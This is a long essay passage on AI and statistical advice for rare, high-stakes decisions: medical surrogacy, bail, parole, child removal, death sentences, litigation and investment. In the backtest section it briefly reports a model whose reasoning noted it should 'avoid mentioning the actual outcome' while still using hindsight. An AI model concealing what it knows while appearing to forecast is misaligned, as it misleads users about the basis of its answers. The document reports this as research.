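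*The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients answered questions about imagined illnesses and their representatives, usually relatives, tried to predict the answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed the matter with them beforehand.

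This result led Rid and Wendler (2014) to propose a *patient preference predictor*. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various conditions, then train a statistical model to predict the answers from facts such as age and religion. The model would then estimate what an unconscious patient would have chosen. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose training a language model on the patient's own writings and past choices, so that the prediction depends less on what similar people want.

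Such a system might also spare relatives some of the guilt of choosing. But there are several objections:

- Nobody can check the prediction against the truth. Researchers can test it on what healthy people say about imagined illnesses, but people often adapt to disabilities they once thought unbearable.
- A prediction from group statistics treats the patient as a typical member of a group. Sharadin (2018) compares this to convicting someone on statistics alone. The personalised version partly avoids the problem, and relatives also rely on generalisations, including assumptions that the patient is like them.
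- A hospital that pays for intensive care might prefer a predictor that recommends stopping. An outside body would have to choose and test the system.
- Many patients care who decides. Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked seriously ill or elderly patients whether, if they lost the ability to decide, doctors should follow their stated wishes on resuscitation or leave the decision to their family and physician. More than 70% chose the family and physician.

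The last objection is the most serious, because greater accuracy in the predictor would not resolve it. A patient who wants a daughter to decide is not wronged if she chooses differently from what a model predicts. Overruling her to follow the prediction would violate the patient's wish that she decide.

If the patient has family, they should therefore have the final say and be able to ask for the prediction as evidence. The prediction should count for more if the patient agreed beforehand to its use, and most of all if the patient has no relatives or friends to speak for them. Even then, a doctor and an independent committee should decide, because they can reconsider a decision to continue treatment but cannot undo a wrong decision to stop it.

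That difference sets a high threshold at first. If ending a life the patient wanted is nine times as bad as two more weeks of unwanted treatment, doctors should stop treatment only when they are more than 90% sure that the patient would refuse it. Suppose a relative who is right 68% of the time believes the patient would refuse, and a predictor that is right 75% of the time gives the same answer. If their errors are independent and the odds were even beforehand, the probability of refusal is 86%, which is too low to stop. After two weeks, scans may show that recovery is very unlikely, and wrongly stopping would then harm the patient much less. If that mistake is now only three times as bad as wrongly continuing, the threshold falls to 75%, and the same evidence is enough to stop.

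## Legal decisions

Among legal decisions, bail has the best evidence. US police arrest roughly 11 million people a year, according to Dobbie and Yang, and in most places a judge sees each defendant within a day or two. The judge mainly has to predict whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. The court usually learns within months whether a released defendant did either, but it never learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, much as doctors who withdraw life support never learn whether the patient would have recovered.

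### Prediction against judges' decisions

The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a machine-learning model on past cases to predict which defendants would miss court. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in *Man and Machine* (2026), courts assign cases to strict and lenient judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For defendants whom even lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved if released.

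Using a model's risk predictions to decide whom to jail could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jailed 42.0% fewer people with no more missed dates, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They paid too much attention to the current charge, so they were lenient with high-risk people accused of something minor and harsh with low-risk people accused of something serious. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than them. These results came from simulations, and no judge had seen the model's advice.

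*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who received recommendations from a risk score. It compared each judge's results with what the score would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice.

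The other 10% of judges did better than the score. They were about as experienced and as lenient as their colleagues, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts in the score similarly but differed in how they used other facts. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money. Some judges can therefore recognise the unusual facts that justify overriding a score, which Meehl called "broken legs", but most mistake irrelevant details for such facts.

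### A trial in which the score did not help

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe the first randomised trial of a risk score in a criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only if the case number ended in an even digit. The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. A local rule then turns it into a recommendation, either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signed promise to return. The table shows the results for the first 1,891 cases, calculated from counts in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

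| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Score recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge and score agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the score made judges agree with it slightly more often but did not significantly change their error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the score alone would have meant requiring bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released without it than the judges did. Following Llama 3, an early open language model, would have had the same effect. But Llama 3 received only the facts behind the score, not the police account of the arrest, so its result is weak evidence of how a current model that reads the whole file would perform.

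Whether the judges were better than the score also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, the judges were clearly better if requiring bail needlessly is at least 0.35 times as bad as failing to require it from someone who then commits a violent crime. At the nine-to-one ratio used earlier for parole, needless bail is only 0.11 times as bad, and the data can't show which was better. The score was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

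### Why the studies disagree

The results probably differ mainly because the studies tested different things. Kleinberg's and Angelova's teams compared judges with algorithms that released the same share of defendants, which tests who is better at ranking defendants by risk. The Dane County analysis tested the score at the strictness the county had chosen. The same score can do better than judges in one comparison and worse in the other. Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released without bail.

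| | People required to pay bail | Needless bail | Risky people released without bail | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 160 | 110 | 270 |
| Score, as strict as the judge | 250 | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Score, stricter | 365 | 240 | 75 | 315 |

The score ranks people better than the judge does, but a strict local rule makes its recommendations worse if both kinds of error are equally bad. A county could fix this by changing the threshold, without a new algorithm.

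Kleinberg's team also used a complex model fitted to local cases, while the PSA applies the same weights to the same few facts everywhere. Dane County's judges may have been unusually good. And the trial tested giving judges advice they could ignore, not replacing their decisions.

A later trial of the PSA in four Utah counties supports the explanation about strictness, because judges there were much harsher than the recommendations. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges granted it in about 20% of cases if they had not seen the score and 28% if they had. Whether the algorithm is harsher than judges therefore depends on where it is used and under which local rule.

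### Predicting what each ruling would do

Ordinary risk scores predict what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. Suppose one defendant has a 40% chance of rearrest without bail and 35% with it, while another has a 30% chance without bail and 5% with it. A risk score would flag the first, although bail would prevent five times as much crime if required of the second. If requiring bail does a tenth as much harm as a new crime, the judge should require it only of the second.

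A *triage score* would estimate the result of each possible ruling. Imai and colleagues distinguish people who would not offend with or without bail, people who would offend only without bail, people who would offend either way, and people who would offend only with bail, for instance because they lost a job. Their method can also count needless bail as an extra harm. When they tested it on the Utah data, whether judges did better with the PSA depended on how these harms were weighed.

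This is a better question for an AI adviser but harder to answer, because nobody sees the same defendant under two rulings. The method assumes that researchers know everything relevant that the judge knew. That is plausible in Utah, where judges decided from paper files that the researchers also obtained, but much less so after a live hearing. Imai and colleagues have so far developed only the framework, not a triage score for any court.

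### Modest effects so far

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on bail, sentencing and parole and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. They found little sign that judges follow the scores blindly. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing fell over time.

Recommendations can still matter in close cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because it gave judges some protection from blame. Fear of blame can also make judges more likely to detain defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct hardly changed.

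These findings concern advice that is weak by current standards. Most of the scores are simple formulas, closer to Burgess's tally of 1928 than to a modern language model. Given one defendant who will get into trouble and one who won't, the pretrial scores in one review rank the first as riskier only 64% to 73% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The modest effects are therefore poor evidence of what a general model could do with a full case file, although judges might ignore its advice too.

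### Language models as judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an invented war crimes appeal. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but sympathy did not. The defendant's character had slightly influenced the human judges.

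In another experiment, judges and AI models decided which state's or country's law applied to a dispute. The judges disagreed with each other and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner.

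Posner sees the AI's strictness as a possible weakness, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people would want them as judges. Whether it is one depends on the legal question. Sympathy for a defendant should not affect which country's law applies, but it can be a lawful reason for a shorter sentence. The experiments therefore support AI advice most strongly where the law leaves the judge little discretion.

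Posner also argues that AI learns from published opinions, which give the official reasons for rulings and may hide the real ones. An AI judge that lacks the hidden reasons is an improvement if they are prejudices, but it may miss something important if they reflect practical knowledge, such as how police will respond to a ruling. Posner expects judges to rely increasingly on AI without always admitting it, but would still want a human to decide a close case.

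Lawfare tested a newer model on questions from a real appeal about TikTok. The model anticipated arguments that a government lawyer had made only after repeated questioning, but it still had trouble when a question included an invented court ruling. A lawyer could exploit that weakness by misquoting a case, so a court should check every citation against a legal database before giving it to the model.

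### An AI arbitrator

AI is likely to decide cases in private arbitration before it does in court, because the parties to an arbitration can agree to use it. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a large US provider of arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The system assesses the claims and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues the final award.

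Bridget McCormack, who runs the association, reviewed lower courts' mistakes as chief justice of Michigan. Feiner reports in *All rise for JudgeGPT* that she accepts that an AI will also make mistakes but points out that it is never short of time. Her argument is strong where a human ruling would be hurried or the dispute is too small to justify a lawyer's fee.

Construction disputes over documents are a sensible place to start because no one has to judge credibility in person, the loss is usually money, and arbitrators have decided many similar cases. But an arbitrator who reviews a persuasive AI draft may miss what it omits. The association could test this by having a second arbitrator decide a random sample of cases without seeing the draft. Consent is also weaker when a company writes AI arbitration into a contract that its customers can't negotiate.

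### When no later event shows who was right

A federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. No later event will show whether the answer was right. If the test is how ordinary people use the word, researchers could survey a few hundred people. Often, though, the only available standard is what other lawyers think, and a reversal on appeal shows only that more senior judges disagreed.

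Disagreement between judges can still reveal errors. Suppose a court randomly assigns similar asylum cases to two judges, and one grants 20% while the other grants 80%. If each case has a right answer, their error rates must average at least 30%, whatever the correct share is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies that found extreme differences between judges in randomly assigned asylum cases, so this kind of error may be common.

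An AI model is easier to test for consistency than a judge, because it can decide the same case a hundred times without remembering it. But a model that gives the same ruling every time may still be wrong, and if it also decided the appeal, it would probably repeat the mistake.

Later events can test only part of a sentencing decision. A new crime is evidence about whether the risk was predicted well, but not about whether eight years was a fair punishment for the original crime. Judging sentences only by reoffending would make the longest ones look best, since people in prison have few chances to commit crimes outside. A court could let an AI estimate the risk and leave the judge to decide how much punishment the crime deserves.

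### Rules on AI in courts

Current rules generally let judges use AI but not let it decide for them. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. Interim guidance issued to US federal courts in July 2025 cautions judges against delegating decisions in cases to AI. Later that year, two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft rulings that contained errors.

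In a February 2026 footnote, a US federal appeals court criticised trial judges' use of AI. Judge Edith Jones wrote that AI must not replace legal judgment and that the public must not think judges outsource that judgment, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges AI Use* (2026). The EU's AI Act classifies systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law as high-risk, and its preamble says that a human must make the final decision.

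These rules protect a judge's formal authority but do little to limit AI's influence. Surveys suggest that most federal judges already use AI in some way. Courts could have judges record a tentative ruling before reading the AI's, and publish how often judges then change their rulings. This would show how much the AI influences their decisions.

### Five decisions compared

| Decision | Harm from a mistake | Rarity | Feedback | Data | Claim to a human hearing |
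|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Needless jail, or a missed court date or new crime | Very common | Months, only for those released | Plentiful | Strong before jail, weak before release |
| Parole after a grave crime | Years of needless prison, or grave violence | Hearings common, grave new crimes rare | Years, only for those released | Many cases, few grave failures | Strong |
| Removal of a child | Abuse or death, or a family needlessly separated | Common for courts, rare for a family | Years, only for the option chosen | Many records, uneven quality | Very strong, for parents and child |
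| Death sentence | Execution of someone who should have lived | Very rare | Almost none | Very little | Strongest |
| Settle or go to trial | Lost money, sometimes ruin | Rare for clients, common for lawyers | A verdict only if the case is tried | Many cases, but settlements often secret | The client already decides |

### Bail

An AI should be able to release low-risk defendants but not to jail anyone. A legislature should set the risk threshold, and anyone the AI doesn't release should promptly see a judge. Because the court sees what happens after each release, it can tighten the threshold if too many people miss court. In Utah, this could free many people whom judges now require to pay for release.

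The judge should then hear what the file leaves out, such as an illness or a job that starts on Monday. Courts should track how each judge's overrides turn out. To detect a judge who does as badly as the average judge in Angelova's study, a court would need results for about 1,900 released defendants. A busy bail court can collect that many. It could then give its better judges more freedom to depart from the AI's advice.

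### Parole after a grave crime

A parole board should make the final decision after a hearing, using the AI's estimate of risk. In the earlier parole example, the board did harm by overruling the AI's refusals, but that example assumed that only 2% of those refusals were mistakes. The share would be far higher for grave violence. If releasing a dangerous prisoner is nine times as bad as holding a harmless one, the AI should recommend refusal whenever the risk is above 10%. It would therefore recommend refusing parole to all of 100 prisoners with a 15% risk, although 85 of them would not commit grave violence.

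The board therefore has many harmless prisoners to identify at a hearing. If it released 40 of the 85 harmless prisoners and mistakenly released two of the 15 dangerous ones, it would prevent 40 units of harm and cause 18. If it released six dangerous prisoners, it would cause 54 units and should have followed the AI. Since boards have a poor record of telling the two groups apart, they should release someone above the threshold only because of a fact they can check, such as a serious illness or a secure place in supervised housing. When a board refuses release, it should explain what would change the decision and when it will review the case again.

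### Removal of a child

A judge should decide whether to take a child from its parents, after hearing from the family and anyone who knows the child. An AI can help decide which reports need an urgent visit. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a tool that helps staff screen calls to a child-abuse hotline. After its introduction, staff made decisions closer to the tool's assessments, but followed it less often when a glitch had made its score wrong. This is encouraging evidence for human review of calls, but a decision about whom to visit is much easier to reverse than a decision to remove a child.

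In decisions about removing a child from home, the AI should compare the actual options, including help at home or a stay with a grandparent, because a child with a 20% chance of serious harm at home may be no safer in a poor foster placement. Families who rely on public services also leave more records, which can make them look riskier than families whose problems are unrecorded. In an emergency, a social worker should be able to remove the child at once, with a court hearing within days. If the judge then sends the child home despite the AI's assessment of grave danger, a second judge should review the case quickly.

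### A death sentence

No AI should be able to impose a death sentence. US courts have imposed fewer than 50 death sentences a year in most recent years, and it often never becomes clear whether the defendant was guilty, so nobody could confirm that an AI had been right in all of the 299 cases needed to rule out a 1% error rate. US law also requires a jury to find the facts that make a defendant eligible for execution, and an AI cannot predict whether anyone deserves to die.

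An AI could still be useful as a one-way safeguard. It could read the whole trial record, look for evidence that the defence missed, and trigger an independent review whenever it found serious grounds for doubt. A mistaken alert would take up reviewers' time and prolong the wait for the victim's family, but a correct one may save an innocent person. About 200 people sentenced to death in the United States since 1973 have later been exonerated, and their cases could be used to test such a system, provided that the outcomes are not in its training data.

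### Settling or going to trial

The client should decide, as lawyers' professional rules already require, and should get separate estimates from the lawyer and an AI. The way the lawyer is paid may skew the lawyer's advice. Suppose a company offers an injured client $300,000, a win at trial would bring $1 million, and the lawyer takes a third of any payment. A trial would take $100,000 worth of the lawyer's time. On average, the client gains from a trial if the chance of winning is above 30%, but the lawyer gains only if it is above 60%. Between those figures, the lawyer has a financial reason to recommend settling.

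An AI adviser without a stake in the fee could expose this conflict, though one supplied by the lawyer's firm might not. Firms can test an adviser's estimates by recording them before trials and comparing them with the verdicts. But this test leaves out cases that settle, which may differ from those that go to trial. A client with a 50% chance of winning may reasonably take the $300,000, because losing would mean going without medical care.

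## Investment decisions

Investors already leave many decisions to machines. Computers place most of the orders on large stock exchanges. A trading firm can see by evening whether its software made money, change the software overnight and cap the loss on any single order. Investors have no such protection when they buy a whole company, back a start-up, set a pension fund's long-term mix of assets or choose how to save for retirement. These decisions tie up money for years, and the investor may never learn whether another choice would have been better.

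Even in frequent trading, smaller AI models seem better at carrying out a strategy than at finding one. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six small and mid-size language models trade US shares in 91 simulated runs. After allowing for market movements and for investment styles such as favouring fast-growing companies, Wang found no statistically significant skill in any run. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. But the models did follow instructions. A rule to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets cut one model's share in stocks by about 30 percentage points.

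People can also misjudge what produced a high return. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Trading Loop*, built a trading system around language models. Its practice account, which used no real money, gained 34.5% in under six months, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But fixed rules had replaced the language models throughout. Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AStockArena*, checked how 13 models reached their trades in Chinese shares. In 73% of the 1,070 cases they audited, they found at least one gap, such as a trade that the available evidence did not support.

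### Why rare commitments teach so little

Results from start-ups arrive slowly, and early results look too good. Tang and Carson (2026), in *DealsFlow*, describe 243 investments by a UK fund. The fund had written off 30% of the companies it had backed at least three years earlier, but none of the 73 it had backed in the previous two years. Ten companies accounted for half the portfolio's value.

Such uneven returns make it hard to tell a good adviser from a bad one. Suppose a fund makes ten equal investments a year. With a good adviser, one deal in fifty returns 50 times the money invested and the rest return half. The fund gets back an average of $1.49 per dollar, of which $1 comes from the rare winners. A bad adviser finds winners half as often, so the fund gets back an average of 99.5 cents per dollar and loses money. The table compares the two advisers' records, assuming each advises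 on the same number of deals and the results arrive immediately.

| Years | Deals each | Good adviser ahead | Level | Bad adviser ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| 5 | 50 | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| 20 | 200 | 73% | 12% | 15% |

After five years, the good adviser has a 36% chance of having found no winners, and the bad adviser is level or ahead more than half the time. Winners also take time to emerge. If they need ten years, the fund would have to wait 30 years for the results in the last row.

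A fund could train an AI adviser on early signs of success, but these may reward the wrong qualities. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) examines 8,815 deals that one Chicago fund considered. The fund's score for a start-up's team helped predict whether it would raise at least $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million or more. The score for its product was a better predictor of raising the larger amount. An AI adviser trained on early fundraising would therefore learn to favour strong teams, and it could look successful for years before anyone noticed that it was missing the most successful start-ups.

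### Human and AI stock analysts

Share-price forecasts provide much more evidence, because analysts make many of them and can check each one within a year. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared human analysts with a machine-learning model trained on company reports and economic data. The AI's forecast was better in 54.5% of cases between 2001 and 2018, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). Correcting the analysts' predictable biases raised their share of wins only from 45.5% to 46.5%, so most of the AI's lead must have come from something else, probably its ability to process large amounts of public information.

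The analysts did better on companies whose value lay in research or a strong team, and on companies in financial trouble or fast-changing industries. They also did better on small companies whose shares seldom trade, according to a 2022 draft by Cao and colleagues. Many companies that funds buy outright have several of these features, so the AI's small average lead on listed shares is weak evidence that it would do better at choosing which companies to buy.

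Combining human and AI forecasts worked best. A model that also received the analysts' forecasts outperformed the AI-only version and avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. Avoiding such errors is especially valuable to a pension fund, which might not recover from one very bad purchase. Because a model made the combined forecast, using the analysts' opinions as one input, the result is a good reason to ask humans for their judgment but not to give them the final say.

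### Venture investors' predictable mistakes

Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies, make avoidable mistakes even when they earn good returns. Davenport trained an algorithm on start-ups that had completed accelerators, short programmes that prepare them for investors, and tested it on later ones. About half of the investments in the test were predictably bad, meaning the money would have done better in shares or bonds. The investors earned 79% in total, 15 points more than the S&P 500, but moving the money from the bad investments into the stock market would have raised their returns by 7 to 41 percentage points. Davenport argues that they gave too much weight to founders' backgrounds, especially in weak companies. Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022) reports his view that good returns make investors overconfident, because they can't see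 how much more they could have earned.

Jang and Kaplan object that Davenport's database describes companies as they are now, not as investors saw them at the time. However, Davenport's original study had already reported that the results hold without the company descriptions, which were the only data not from the time of the accelerator. The study values a company at zero if it has no sale, flotation or large funding round within five years. This counts slow successes as failures, so the true share of bad investments may be lower. The study also covers only companies that received money, so it can't be used to estimate how many winners the investors missed.

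Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, studied French companies with and without venture funding and found that investors passed on some that predictably did well. The investors favoured male founders, graduates of elite schools and founders based in Paris more than their results justified. However, the data don't show which companies the investors had considered.

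Jang and Kaplan could follow the companies their fund turned down. The table shows what happened to those in the Midwest, the fund's target region.

| The fund's decision | Raised at least $10 million | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected without close analysis | 7% | 56% |
| Analysed closely, then rejected | 15% | 32% |
| Backed | 32% | 26% |

The fund's partners could evidently tell good companies from bad ones, although the fund's backing may also have helped the companies they chose. An AI adviser would have to improve on the partners' judgment, not just on chance. The researchers followed the rejected companies through a commercial database, so other funds could track their own rejections at little cost.

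### Language models as start-up investors

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine language models could predict which of 9,000 anonymised founders would succeed. Founders counted as successful if their company was sold or floated for more than $500 million, or raised more than that. GPT-4o had the best overall score, and 29% of the founders it picked succeeded. The figure for leading venture firms is only 5.6%, but they choose from a population in which 1.9% succeed, compared with 9% in the test. If GPT-4o were equally good at telling founders apart in the real population, about 7% of its picks would succeed, only slightly more than for the leading firms.

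Of the founders DeepSeek-V3 picked, 59% were successful, but it picked only 3% of all the successful founders, about 24 of 810. A fund that followed its picks would avoid many failures but miss almost all the successful founders. The models were also given only the founders' backgrounds and the start-up's industry, not its product, which Jang and Kaplan's results suggest matters more for big successes.

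DealsFlow, the system that Tang and Carson describe, can also assess the business. It reads a start-up's pitch, searches for supporting evidence and scores the company. The system was tested on 142 investments at least three years old. In 71% of pairings between a company that survived and one that the fund wrote off, it gave the survivor the higher score. Ranking companies by the size of the fund's first investment, a rough sign of its confidence, put the survivor higher only 51% of the time, about as often as chance. But the system searched the present-day web, where successful companies leave more evidence, and its language model's training data extended beyond the dates of most of the outcomes. Tang and Carson accept that hindsight may explain some or all of the result.

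### Backtests that already contain the answer

A *backtest* applies an investment method to past data to see how it would have performed. The test is contaminated if the method uses information that nobody had at the time. Backtests of language models are especially prone to this because the models' training text describes what happened next.

In *Forecasting With LLMs*, Merchant and Levy (2026) told a model that it was January 2021 and asked which three companies Microsoft would want to buy in the next two years. In seven of eight attempts, it named Activision Blizzard, whose purchase Microsoft announced a year later. In one attempt, the model's reasoning included a note to "avoid mentioning the actual outcome". Telling a model to ignore later events therefore does not reliably stop it from using them.

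A model can also seem skilled at picking shares because it remembers how they moved. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested a way of suppressing such memories in five models. Suppressing them cut one model's average backtested return by 67%. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that the apparent benefit of memory disappeared for events after a model's training data ended.

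Backtests can mislead even when the model has no memory of the period tested. A list of today's large companies leaves out those that were once large but have since shrunk or failed, an omission called *survivorship bias*. Wang's 56 large companies returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund. According to *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), much of language models' advantage in trading disappeared in an earlier test once researchers controlled for survivorship and hindsight. Mistiming news by a few hours can also change the result. In Wang's data, a simple rule for trading on company news gained 0.32% per trade when the backtest treated evening headlines as available that afternoon, but lost 0.07% when the rule had to wait for them.

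A clean test is possible when outcomes arrive quickly. In *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) trained a system on 1,244 deals to predict whether announced takeovers would go ahead, then tested it on 404 later ones. They used only dated documents and models whose training data ended before the test period. They scored forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower scores are better, and gave completed and failed deals equal weight. The system scored 0.151, compared with 0.199 for probabilities inferred from share prices and 0.201 or worse for general models with the same information.

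That test was practical because takeovers usually close or collapse within months. It does not show whether the buyer was wise to buy, which may take ten years to judge. A clean test of that judgment for a model trained up to 2026 would need purchases made after that date, so it could not finish before 2036, when the model would be long out of date.

### One model, thousands of investors

An AI adviser used by many investors can advise on the same kind of decision thousands of times at once, even if each investor rarely faces it. Suppose 1,000 pension funds each face a choice that an adviser gets wrong 5% of the time. If the funds use separate advisers that err independently, about 50 funds will make a mistake. If they share one adviser that makes the same mistake for everyone, there is a 95% chance that no fund makes a mistake and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

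Whether 1,000 funds share one adviser or use separate ones, the average number of mistakes is 50. But a shared adviser can lead all 1,000 funds to sell the same assets together, which would drive down the price for all of them. The shared adviser is therefore more dangerous, although no fund could discover this from its own record. An investment committee that compares only average accuracy will overlook the risk.

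*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded cryptocurrencies with users' own money for three weeks in early 2026, all using the same language model. Choosing different suppliers may not prevent investors from getting similar advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) got similar results for household saving and investing from GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. They cite surveys in which about half of adults in the United States and Britain reported using AI tools for financial guidance.

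In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that AI-guided investors could worsen a market shock by acting alike. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring firms' use of AI.

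One advantage of a shared model is that its supplier can correct a flaw for everyone. Regulators should therefore test the most popular models on the same invented crises and ask large funds which models they rely on. A fund can protect itself by recording its own estimate before it sees the AI's.

### AI in the boardroom

Some companies have given AI systems a formal place on their boards. In 2024, the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC made a system called Aiden Insight a non-voting board observer. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that its system SKAI had joined the board as a voting member. Kazakhstan's company law has reserved board seats for natural persons, so the legal force of SKAI's vote is doubtful.

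An AI's vote on a board may matter less than the attention it attracts would suggest. One extra vote changes the result only when the other directors are almost evenly split, but an AI that prepares the briefing papers can influence every director. A board can measure this influence, as suggested for judges, by having directors record their views before they read the papers.

Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, requires directors to be natural persons. Directors may rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, but this rule was not written with AI in mind. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by its chief executive. Directors who approved a purchase after skimming an AI's summary could face similar liability.

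Trustees of most private US pension plans must act solely in the members' interest and with the care of a prudent person who knows the field. Courts judge them mainly by how they reached a decision, not by how it turned out. This standard suits rare decisions, where a good result may be luck. It could also count against trustees who ignore an AI adviser with a strong record and can't explain why. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority has no separate rules for AI, as Tang and Carson explain, and relies on existing ones that hold senior managers accountable.

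### Four commitments compared

| Decision | Harm from a mistake | Rarity | Feedback | Data | Whose money and aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a company | A large loss that is hard to reverse | Every few years for a fund, common worldwide | Years, and only for purchases made | Good on listed companies, poor on private ones | Pensioners' or shareholders' |
| Backing a start-up | A small stake lost, or a huge gain missed | Several a year for a fund | 8–12 years | Many founders, very few big winners | The fund's clients' |
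| A pension fund's long-term allocation | Lower pensions or higher contributions | Every few years | Decades | One history of the markets | The members' and employers' |
| A household's pension choice | A poorer retirement | A few times in a life, common across the population | Decades | Good on markets, poor on personal wishes | The household's |

### Buying a company

An investment committee or board should make the final decision to buy a company, because the AI's record on such purchases doesn't yet justify giving it that authority. The AI and at least one person should first estimate the company's value separately, and the committee should set a maximum price before bidding begins. Otherwise, in the excitement of an auction, the committee may bid more than any of the estimates.

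When the two estimates differ widely, the committee can investigate the reason. Suppose the AI values a company at $400 million and the committee values it at $600 million, mainly because they disagree about whether its customers will stay. The committee could interview those customers, or offer $400 million now and up to $200 million later if they do stay. The second option protects the fund without settling whose forecast is better. If the seller refuses both, the committee should pay more than the AI's estimate only if it has a fact that the AI lacked and that someone outside the deal can check.

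### Backing a start-up

An AI should be able to refer a start-up to a fund's partners, but not to reject one before they see it. DealsFlow does almost the reverse. It can automatically reject a company whose score is too low, but only a human can approve an investment. The human check therefore guards against bad investments, which cost less than missed winners. In the earlier example, each dollar invested loses 50 cents if the company fails and earns a profit of $49 if it is a winner. The action threshold is therefore about 1%, so a company with a 2% chance of being a winner is worth backing.

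A fund can't back every company above that threshold or read every application closely. It should let either the AI or a partner nominate a company for discussion, review a random sample of those that neither nominated, and track every company it rejects. AI can make this practical by saving analysts' time. In Tang and Carson's small trial, it cut their time per application from 45 minutes to 19, although 14 of its 20 reports needed corrections.

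Partners should make most of the final choices for now, partly because they must also persuade founders and negotiate terms. But each stake is small, so a fund could let the AI choose a tenth of its first investments. That would limit the possible loss and create a record of the AI's unfiltered choices.

### A pension fund's long-term allocation

A pension fund's trustees should decide how large a loss the fund can bear before it must cut pensions or ask employers for more money. A simple, published rule should then determine the mix of shares, bonds and other assets, and software should keep the fund close to that mix.

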